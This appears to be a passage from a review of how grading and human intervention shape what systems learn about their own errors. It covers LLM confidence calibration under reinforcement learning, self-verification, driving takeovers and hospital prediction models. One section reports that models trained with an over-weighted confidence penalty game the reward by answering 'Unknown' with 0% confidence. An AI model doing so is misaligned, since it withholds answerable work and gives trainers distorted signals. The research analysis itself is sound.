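Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured the effect of automatic grading by training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on maths problems with GRPO. The model's mean confidence, based on the probability it gave to its own output, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The table gives averages over five maths tests for this internal confidence and for the confidence the model states in words.

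| Measure | Internal, before | Internal, after | Stated, before | Stated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfidence | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that training with verifiable rewards damages calibration, but their figures are mixed. Calibration error fell on both measures because accuracy rose. Overconfidence, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose for internal confidence but fell for stated confidence. The reported overconfidence is also larger than the calibration error, which is impossible under their definition because it makes overconfidence a part of that error. They may have averaged over only the overconfident answers.

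The fall in AUROC is clearer. After accuracy rose by 11 points, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Ma and colleagues also prove that a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on one right response to each question. On a new question that resembles the old ones, the model can still put a probability near 1 on one response even when that response is wrong.

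Damani and colleagues' results show that a model's calibration error can improve while its stated confidence becomes useless. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs so that some answers would be uncertain. After training with right-or-wrong rewards, accuracy had risen from 40% to 63% and calibration error had fallen from 0.53 to 0.37. The trained model had a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that is right 63% of the time and states 100% confidence in every answer would get exactly the same calibration error, Brier score and AUROC. On six test sets of other kinds, where training barely changed accuracy, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

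Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found smaller changes in Qwen3-8B. Its AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.732 on eight maths tests and fell from 0.657 to 0.642 on eight general reasoning tests. Thousands of accurate marks did not make a model's confidence a noticeably better guide to its errors in any of these experiments.

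The models in all three experiments were small by current standards. Reasoning at length can also help calibration. Damani and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which reasoning models became better calibrated by reflecting on their uncertainty, although one of the studies also found that deeper reasoning could make overconfidence worse.

### Solving problems and judging solutions

A model with poor confidence scores might still recognise a wrong solution if asked directly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* by using the checker's marks in two ways. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same maths problems for 1,000 steps each.

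In generation training, the model earned a reward for solving a problem. In self-verification training, it first solved problems without reward, and the checker marked its solutions. The model was then given a problem with one of its own solutions, judged whether the solution was correct, and earned a reward only if its verdict matched the checker's. The researchers gave it equal numbers of right and wrong solutions so that it couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

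They then asked all the models to judge solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts and the change in percentage points from the untrained model.

| Model size | Before training | After generation training | After self-verification training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% (+0.4) | 62.3% (+16.7) |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% (−4.6) | 65.7% (+5.9) |
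| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% (+4.4) | 69.5% (+5.0) |

Chen and colleagues' main claim is that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to check solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model is a clear exception, since training it to generate solutions improved its checking nearly as much as training it to judge them. Across the three model sizes, generation training changed checking performance by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

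This table doesn't measure self-monitoring either, because the solutions came from another model. The evidence on models' own solutions comes from the smallest model. Training it to solve problems (generation training) didn't improve its judgement of its own answers, but self-verification training improved it a great deal. Chen and colleagues also had the model answer each problem many times and take a majority vote, with and without its own verdicts on the answers. Across four tests, adding the verdicts changed accuracy by between −2.2 and +0.2 points after generation training, and by between 0 and +3.4 points after self-verification training. The 3.4-point gain was on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, so it amounts to one more problem solved.

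Training the models in judgement also taught them to solve problems. From the smallest model to the largest, their average accuracy on six maths tests was 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% after generation training. The largest model used about a quarter as much text to reach its score as it did with generation training.

A model can get better at judging other models' solutions without getting better at judging its own. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 released models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine kinds of task. They measured how much accuracy a system could gain by asking for new solutions until the checking model accepts one:

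$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted solutions that are right} - \text{share of all solutions that are right}.$$

Suppose 60% of a model's solutions are right, and the checking model accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Then 69% of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of 9 points over the unchecked solutions. Lu and colleagues found that training for reasoning reduced this gain when models checked their own solutions but increased it when they checked solutions from other model families. Stronger solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions if they or a related model had written them. *FABSVer*, a 2026 paper on self-verification, also reports that models trained with verifiable rewards tend to judge their own wrong solutions as correct.

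The gain from a second check can be small for a harmless reason, though. A model that already checked its work while solving a problem has fewer detectable errors left. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, give some direct evidence that verifiable rewards help models check their own work. They trained Qwen3-8B on hard maths problems until its accuracy stopped rising, then let it judge, criticise and revise its own solutions for up to 20 rounds. Its checks led to only slightly better final answers than the original Qwen3-8B's checks did. Training a checker directly on whether its verdicts were right also helped only a little.

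They think the mark contains too little information. A checker can learn from it that a solution is wrong, but not that step four ignored a boundary case. Their remedy is to show a copy of the model a reference solution and have it write a verdict and comments on a failed attempt. The checker then learns to produce similar output without the reference. It learned more from the verdict and comments together than from the verdict alone. On problems that the original model solved less than a fifth of the time, this training raised final accuracy from 20.6% to 27.4%. When the trained and untrained checkers accepted the same share of solutions, the share of accepted solutions that were right was three to five times higher with the trained checker. The gain on hard science questions was larger, from 11.4% to 42.4%.

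Models can learn some ability to check simple facts without being graded. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The training text only stated the facts, yet the models could tell a right answer from a wrong one before they could produce the right answer. The researchers then rewrote the text with a new answer to each question, without marking the old answers as wrong. The models gave the new answers when asked, but still accepted the old ones when judging them. Silent repair of a model's errors would be expected to have the same effect, improving its answers without teaching it to recognize the old errors.

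### Scoring the confidence as well as the answer

If the missing ingredient is a reason to predict the mark, developers can add one. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, asks the model for an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and subtracts a Brier score from the usual reward:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 100% earns 0.20 on average, and so does stating 20%. Stating 60% earns 0.36, the most possible. In general, a model that states its true chance of success $p$ earns

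$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which grows with $p$. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its real chance of success.

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with a separate classifier, a second language model that learned to predict whether the first one's answers were right.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
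|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

All three training methods use the same kind of label, a mark for each answer. Calibration error was 0.37 for a model trained with the marks only as rewards for its answers, 0.07 when the marks were used to train a classifier on that same model's answers, and 0.03 when they were used to score a model's own confidence. These results strongly support the optimistic prediction, provided that training makes the model predict the marks.

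Scoring the model's confidence during training matters more than instructing it to reflect. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was still only 0.09 when they told it to skip that analysis.

Calibration and discrimination didn't improve equally. An AUROC of 0.69 means that, ignoring ties, the RLCR model still gave a wrong answer higher confidence than a right one in nearly a third of comparisons. The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards also had a useful signal that it didn't state, the average probability of the words in its final answer. On HotpotQA, this signal had an AUROC of 0.72, higher than RLCR's, despite a calibration error of 0.36. Like the squeezed model in the earlier comparison, it gave a useful ranking but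 the wrong percentages. The signal was unreliable, though, with an AUROC of only 0.52 when the model was trained and tested on maths.

Related methods use the model's confidence in more than a single answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list several answers with a confidence score for each. In one example, the model gives a feverish patient who is coughing up blood a 40% chance of tuberculosis and 30% each of pneumonia and bronchitis. The paper reports better calibration for the list as a whole. Such a list may be particularly useful after ordinary training, which tends to make a model repeat one answer, so that disagreement among its samples becomes a weaker warning of error. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model was mostly confident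 when wrong before confidence training, but afterwards most of its errors carried low confidence.

### When a model can game a confidence reward

A Brier score would be a bad reward on its own, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. RLCR removes this incentive by adding a point for a right answer, and Tan and colleagues worked out when, in general, such a reward is enough.

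Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. They require three things.

- More confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer and never raises it for a wrong one.
- A model with a chance $p$ of being right earns the most by stating $c=p$.
- The expected reward for an honest model never falls as $p$ rises, so it never pays to give a worse answer.

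The second condition means that the slopes of the two rewards must balance at every $p$:

$$p\,f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p) = 0.$$

If they do, the honest model's expected reward $p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$ rises with $p$ at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$. The third condition then requires that a right answer never earn less than a wrong one given with the same confidence. By the first condition, the gap between the two rewards never shrinks as confidence rises, so we only need to check it near zero confidence.

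For a Brier score with weight $k$, the rewards are $f(c)=1-k(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $g(c)=-kc^2$ for a wrong one. At zero confidence, a right answer earns $1-k$ and a wrong one earns 0, so $k$ can be at most 1 if a right answer should never earn less than a wrong one. RLCR uses exactly 1. If a developer doubles the weight to penalize overconfidence more, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports it honestly loses 0.12 points on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence loses nothing, so it scores better than honest reporting whenever the chance of being right is between 0 and 50%.

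Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with several such rewards. The table shows accuracy on their version of HotpotQA, in which paragraphs are missing.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right or wrong, minus the Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right or wrong, minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
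| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy had its largest relative drop on the hard questions, as the calculation predicts. Models that gamed a reward sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Here the model was giving up on many questions it could have answered, though declining to answer can be sensible in other cases. The doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of maths problems but did no noticeable harm on another.

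The plain right-or-wrong reward meets a weak version of the three conditions. A model's confidence doesn't affect this reward, so the model gains nothing by manipulating its confidence or by reporting it honestly. This reward produced the most overconfident models in Tan and colleagues' experiments. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that meet the conditions but punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. The trained models mostly leaned in the expected direction, so a developer who fears missed errors more than false alarms has some control over the balance.

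### Why a sound reward can still be hard to learn from

These conditions describe the best possible model under a reward, but training may not produce that model. Ma and colleagues prove that in an overconfident model whose confidence tends to be higher on right responses, the change that most improves accuracy conflicts with the change that improves calibration. On their five maths tests, RLCR averaged 56.5% accuracy, while ordinary training reached 60.4%, or 57.4% when the model also had to state a confidence. Wang and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy with the same base model, with RLCR scoring 65.3% on maths and ordinary training 64.2%.

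Ma and colleagues' own method, DCPO, uses the mark for the answer to train only the model's reasoning and answer, and a separate reward to train only its confidence. The target for the confidence combines the mark for that answer with the share of right answers in the group the model gave to the same question. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128.

Its confidence reward is the negative of the distance between the stated confidence and the target. Tan and colleagues point out that this reward doesn't meet the honesty condition. If the target were only the mark for each answer, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best by stating 100%. Including the group's success rate in the target reduces this incentive to state extreme confidence.

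Wang and colleagues identified another obstacle. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries, and models rarely try stating low confidence. Before training, the three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, whether or not the answer was right. The push towards any particular confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it:

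$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating value $i$, $\eta_i$ is the network's score for that value, $u_i$ is its expected reward and $J$ is the average reward over all values. Suppose the true chance of success is 30%, and the model states 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and 30% in the other one. With a Brier reward, the push towards 30% is about 0.004. If it stated each value half the time, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times stronger.

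Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a confidence target halfway between its own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong) and the question's success rate. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one. The researchers balance the examples so that every target value appears equally often. They then fine-tune the model on the confidence targets for all the answers, but on the reasoning from only the right ones, so that it learns to give wrong answers lower confidence without learning the reasoning that led to them.

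| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maths: accuracy | Maths: AUROC | Maths: calibration error | General: accuracy | General: AUROC | General: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 64.2% | 0.732 | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR alone | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
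| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |

Wang and colleagues describe a training run in which RLCR lowered calibration error without raising AUROC, and they conclude that the model had only shifted between a few percentages it used often. In their test results, however, RLCR raised AUROC on maths from 0.719 to 0.824 without any preparation. CalibSFT still improved both measures for RLCR and for each of the four other confidence-training methods, including DCPO.

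Without CalibSFT, the RLCR model's confidence barely changed with the difficulty of the questions. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

All the training questions were maths problems, and the benefits carried over only partly to general reasoning. Even the combined method had a calibration error of 0.182 on general reasoning questions, twice its error on maths. CalibSFT alone nearly halved the untrained model's calibration error on general questions but lowered its AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. This means its confidence percentages were closer to the real success rates but less useful for telling which answers were wrong.

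## What records of deployed systems show

A verifiable reward depends on checking how each attempt ends. On the road and in hospitals, people often step in before that point, so the outcome is censored. The record doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had intervened, and car makers and hospitals have had to estimate that.

### Takeovers that leave the driver guessing

Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and the test version of Full Self-Driving. These drivers have to watch the road and take over when necessary, much like the operator of the metal-parts arm. Many took over before the car had made a mistake, because they expected one. "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened," one of them said. Another took over for fear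 of a head-on collision at 40 miles an hour, despite believing that the car would have corrected itself.

Other takeovers had nothing to do with danger. Drivers took control because they were in a hurry, enjoyed driving, or were embarrassed in front of other people by the car's odd lane changes. All of these look the same in a log that stores only the moment of takeover, so a detector trained on it would partly learn about the driver's schedule and mood. The interviews can't show how common each reason is, because the researchers found their volunteers in online Tesla communities and 91% were men.

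Tesla's systems also monitor themselves and sometimes return control to the driver. Some drivers reported urgent alerts to take over when they could see no reason for them, in one case on an empty freeway at night. These may have been false alarms, but the drivers had no way to check.

### Simulating the seconds after a takeover

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses simulation to estimate what would have happened if its trained operators had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company did this for every takeover.

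1. The simulation starts the driving software from the car's recorded position, speed and acceleration, feeds it the recorded sensor data and lets it drive on for a few seconds.
2. It checks whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded path of another road user.
3. If it does, a model of human collision avoidance replaces that recorded path. The model predicts when the other person would have reacted and how hard they would have braked or swerved.
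4. If the two still touch, Waymo estimates how severe the collision would have been.

The third step is necessary because other people reacted to what the operator did. Suppose the software starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up again, so the car behind never brakes. In the simulation the Waymo car slows down, and the recorded path of the car behind runs into it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

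In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with an operator on board. They also drove 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. Schwall and colleagues count 47 contacts, including very minor ones. Of these, 18 were real and 29 were simulated. Two of the 29 correspond to real contacts that would have been worse if the operator hadn't taken over.

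More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in the simulation. At least 27 led to contact, so there were more than 27,000 takeovers in total. Waymo counts every switch to manual control, and only a tiny fraction involved safety. A detector that treated every takeover as a prevented collision would be wrong more than 999 times in 1,000, a far more extreme version of the needless stops in case (c) of the robot-arm example. Waymo's analysts also look for near misses, so some of the other takeovers may still have prevented a mistake.

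The simulated outcomes depend on assumptions about how other people react. Waymo's model produces a single reaction to each situation, while real drivers differ in how quickly they respond, and a fraction of a second can decide whether two cars touch. In one case, a car came the wrong way late at night. The simulated Waymo car stopped in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 miles an hour. The analysts had assumed the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, but an alert driver might have avoided the collision.

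The 65,000 driverless miles provide a small check, because no operator was on board to intervene and hide the outcome. One contact occurred in those miles. With an operator on board, there was about one real or simulated contact per 133,000 miles, and at that rate about half a contact would be expected in the driverless miles. One contact is compatible with that rate, but also with a rate several times higher.

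Nearly all 47 contacts involved a mistake by another road user, such as running a red light, so even perfect simulations would give a detector few examples of the car's own errors. Waymo uses the simulations mainly to improve and test its software. For the published counts, it simulated the version that was driving at the time, because it had already used what it learned from those takeovers to improve newer versions.

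### Training on a driving model's mistakes

A developer can also collect a driving model's mistakes without letting it drive. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) recorded people driving in Switzerland and computed what a camera-based model would have done at each moment. They labelled a scene hazardous if the model's steering or speed differed from the person's by more than a set amount at any point in the next two seconds. They then trained a second network to predict that label.

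The researchers split about 150,000 recorded sequences into three equal parts, one to train the driving model, one to train the failure detector and one to test both. The detector needed its own part because a model makes fewer mistakes on data it was trained on. A detector trained on that same data would underestimate how often the model fails on new roads.

In the test, the detector chose the scenes in which a person should drive. Hecker and colleagues compared this with handing over to the person at regular intervals for the same share of the time. When the person drove a quarter of the time, they reported that the detector improved safety over regular handovers by 19% if a difference of 5 degrees or 2 km/h counted as a failure, and by 154% if the limits were 10 degrees and 5 km/h. The detector also did better than an alarm based on the driving model's own uncertainty.

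Like SafeDAgger's labels, these labels mark disagreement with a person rather than failure. The model had no route information, so it couldn't predict which way the driver would turn at a junction. Many of the cases labelled as failures were at junctions, and some of them were probably reasonable driving towards a different destination.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, train a driving model on the second before each takeover, the kind of data that Sirius removes. Their model, TakeVLA, writes a short instruction to itself with a reason and then drives accordingly. No person takes part. The car drives in a simulator, and the overseer is a rule-based program with full knowledge of the simulated world. It takes over for 2.5 seconds in any of three situations:

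- it would slow down behind another vehicle, and the model hasn't reacted for half a second;
- the car will hit something within a second if nothing changes speed;
- the car is stuck in dense traffic because it has missed its chances to change lanes.

The overseer hadn't yet acted in the second before the takeover, so there is no correct steering or braking to copy. Training for that second uses only text, such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". The table shows the effect of adding each part of the method in the first of three rounds. Time to collision is the distance to a road user ahead divided by the speed at which the car is closing in.

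| Training data | Driving score (out of 100) | Routes completed in time without a violation | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original training | 84.8 | 64.8% | 7.23 seconds |
| Takeovers, with more urgent text | 86.7 | 68.0% | 7.53 seconds |
| The same, plus the second before each takeover | 87.3 | 68.4% | 7.99 seconds |
| The same, plus practice in reconstructed takeover scenes | 87.8 | 68.8% | 8.16 seconds |

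Including the second before the takeover increased the safety margin more than any other part of the method, but it hardly changed the share of routes completed. After three rounds, the average time to collision was 11.76% longer than at the start. The car's speed relative to other traffic stayed almost the same, so the larger margin doesn't come from driving slowly everywhere.

These results suggest that TakeVLA reacts to hazards earlier. The researchers didn't measure how often its written warnings were right, so it may warn of many collisions that would never happen. Its labels are more consistent than a human driver's would be, since the overseer always follows the same three rules.

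The safety margin stopped growing after the first round. The researchers think this is probably because the overseer knows things that the car's front camera can't show. If the overseer takes over because of a vehicle outside the camera's view, nothing in the learner's input explains the label. An overseer with better information can therefore be more reliable but harder to learn from.

### When treatment hides a correct warning

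In hospitals, the person who steps in is often responding to the system's own alarm, whereas a robot's operator prevents failures whether or not the robot gave any warning. A doctor who acts on a model's warnings mainly prevents the harm that the model predicted correctly, and the cases it missed stay in the record.

Invented numbers can illustrate Balcarcel and colleagues' example of the sepsis model, which warns of dangerously low blood pressure. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of those 100 would develop low blood pressure without extra treatment. It misses 20 cases among the other 900. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent 45 of the 60 cases.

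| Measure | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop low blood pressure | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Other patients who do | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Share of warnings that look correct | 60% | 15% |
| Share of cases that the model flagged | 75% | 43% |

The model's predictions are as good as before, but the records make 85 of its 100 warnings look false.

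Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this effect by adding simulated treatments to the data of a published hospital model. The model's apparent AUROC dropped significantly as the treatments became more frequent and more effective, although its predictions never changed. In a second simulation, where the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the apparent share of cases that the model flagged was off by about 40% of its true value, and the apparent share of its warnings that were correct was off by about 65%.

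They also derived a correction. Let $D$ be a recorded case of harm, $A$ a warning, and $E$ the change in the overall rate of harm that the model has brought about. Then

$$\text{true share of correct warnings} = P(D \mid A) - \frac{E}{P(A)}.$$

In the sepsis example, the model prevented 45 cases among 1,000 patients, so $E=-0.045$. The correction gives $0.15 + 0.045/0.10 = 0.60$, the correct value. In Ansari and colleagues' simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones.

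A real hospital doesn't know $E$, so it has to estimate how much the treatment helps by comparing treated and untreated patients. That comparison is reliable only if the records contain every relevant difference between the two groups, and nobody can test this from the records alone. The correction also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its warnings.

### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

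If the hospital retrains the sepsis model on its records, the new model learns that the flagged patients have a 15% risk. If doctors give extra treatment only when the risk is above 30%, they stop giving it to these patients, and 60 of the next 100 develop low blood pressure. The next retraining puts the risk back at 60%, so doctors resume the extra treatment and the recorded risk falls again.

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed this process for successive models that each learn only from the latest outcomes. The scores eventually alternate between two values if people respond to them strongly enough, but settle at a single value if people respond weakly enough. That single value already includes the effect of the treatment the scores prompt.

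Settling isn't a good result either. Suppose that doctors treat the flagged patients more intensively the higher the score, so that a score of $\rho$ prevents a share $\rho$ of the cases. The next model then learns

$$\rho_{\text{new}} = 0.6\,(1-\rho_{\text{old}}).$$

The first model's score of 60% lowers the rate of low blood pressure to 24%. The second model's score is therefore 24%, so doctors do less and the rate rises to about 46%. Later models give scores of 33%, 40% and so on, until the score settles at 37.5%. At that point 37.5% of the patients develop low blood pressure, so the score is perfectly calibrated on the hospital's records. But more patients develop it than under the first model, which looked badly overconfident because only 24% did.

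Akhil Vaid and colleagues estimated the damage in a simulation using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. Specificity is the share of survivors for whom the model correctly raises no alarm. According to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting*, the comparison held the share of deaths the model caught at 90%, so the loss was entirely due to extra false alarms.

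One model can also make another less accurate. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the researchers developed it after a kidney-injury model had already been in use. When both were introduced together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital that logs how doctors respond to one model may therefore misread the outcomes if another model prompted the treatment.

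*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of a Scottish national risk score. According to the paper, family doctors already see scores from the third version and may act on them, which could affect the data for the fourth.

### When good calibration is a bad sign

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't get the machine and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts that similar patients have no chance of survival, and better machines can't change that prediction because none of these patients receive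 one.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients in this way and still separate good outcomes from bad ones as well as before, or better. They also prove, for a simple setting in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after it begins to guide treatment is useless for treatment decisions. If it had changed any outcomes, its old predictions would no longer match them.

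The same reasoning applies to a robot's failure alarm. Suppose that 80% of the attempts it flags would fail without intervention, and operators start stepping in when it sounds. If 80% of the flagged attempts still fail, the operators aren't preventing any failures. If the alarm is useful, fewer than 80% will fail, so it should look overconfident in the records.

### Recovering the missing outcomes in medicine

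Liley and colleagues suggest keeping a hold-out set of patients for whom doctors don't see the score. This is like letting the robot arm finish some of its doubtful grips without intervention, and it has the same drawback. Ansari and colleagues point out that once doctors rely on a model, hiding its warnings may put patients at risk. Balcarcel and colleagues would instead randomise whole hospital units, so that some use the model and others don't. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

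Randomly withholding a model's advice is easier to justify when doing so causes little harm. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates a model that advises doctors against laboratory tests whose results it can predict. If doctors always follow the advice, the hospital never finds out whether those predictions were right. Giving more weight to the cases where doctors ignored the advice doesn't solve the problem, because their reasons may not be in the records. The paper proposes withholding the advice in some cases, chosen using only the model's output and a random number. Some patients would then have unnecessary blood tests, which is much less harmful than withholding a sepsis warning.

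Other remedies change the data the model learns from. The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* reports that retraining on the full history is more robust than updating on recent data alone. The older records include outcomes from before the model influenced treatment, although they may reflect outdated care.

A model can also estimate the outcome under each treatment separately, such as the risk of low blood pressure with and without fluids. Balcarcel and colleagues say this should ideally be done with data from randomised trials. Just adding treatment to the model's inputs can make its predictions worse. Doctors treat sicker patients more, so an ordinary model may associate treatment with danger. Ansari and colleagues warn that it may then predict an even higher risk for patients whom the treatment has protected.

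Vaid and colleagues recommend recording how and when predictions influence decisions, since most of the proposed remedies depend on this information. Such records resemble the logged interventions in case (a) but are harder to interpret, because a doctor may give fluids for reasons unrelated to the warning, whereas a takeover at least shows that the operator was worried about the robot.

### What routine monitoring can detect

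Most of this medical evidence comes from theory and simulation. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) looked at the records of two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

One model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. For two and a half years, the ratio of actual to predicted returns showed no clear trend, but in the last year it may have begun to fall. Davis and colleagues note that a fall could mean better care or worse calibration, which the ratio alone can't distinguish.

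The other predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days and informs doctors when a patient arrives. During its first year, there was one such case for every 19 patients it flagged. In February 2021 the figure jumped to 136 because the hospital had started using the model for a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, it was 22. Successful prevention could have contributed to the small rise from 19 to 22, but so could chance or a slightly less accurate model.

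Neither Waymo nor Vanderbilt deliberately varied how reliably people stepped in, so their records can show that intervention hides outcomes, but not whether a system would have learned more about its errors from a less reliable overseer. Comparing careful overseers with careless ones wouldn't answer that question either, because people probably watch more closely when the task is dangerous or the system is new.

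Software agents, such as language models that edit programs, pose the same problem. Suppose that in 1,000 tasks an agent stops to ask 100 questions and users interrupt it 50 times. These counts would not show that the agent is better than its users at noticing errors, because many of its questions may concern vague instructions, as in Overman and Bayati's cryptocurrency scenario, and some interruptions may mean only that the user has changed their mind. Neither count includes errors that both the agent and the user missed.

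A developer could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning tasks to close or light review. The developer could then train one copy of the agent on each set of logs and have both copies work on new tasks without correction. Marking the results would show which copy was better at recognising its own errors.

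## Studies of people who receive constant feedback while learning

Psychologists have run versions of this experiment on people for decades. They randomly assign learners to frequent or occasional feedback, let them practise, and then test them without feedback. Most of the tasks are simple movements, such as sliding a handle along a track in exactly one second. The feedback is often "knowledge of results", meaning the learner hears or sees the outcome after an attempt, for example "1,080 milliseconds".

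The later test is necessary because people can score well during practice without retaining much. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, describe an experiment by Landauer and Bjork in which people learned names. When three tests of a name came back to back, people got about 95% right during practice but only 33% half an hour later. With four or five other items before each test, they got 43% right during practice and 41% later. Learners' own impressions can also be wrong, and in a keyboard training study that Schmidt and Bjork cite, people preferred the schedules that taught them least. Researchers therefore use retention tests, which repeat the task after a break, and transfer tests, which usually change the task or its conditions.

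### The guidance hypothesis

In a 1984 review, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed what became known as the guidance hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, frequent feedback guides learners towards the right movement, so they do well in practice. But they come to rely on it and neglect what they see, hear and feel, so they don't learn to detect their own errors. When the feedback stops, their movements become less accurate without their noticing.

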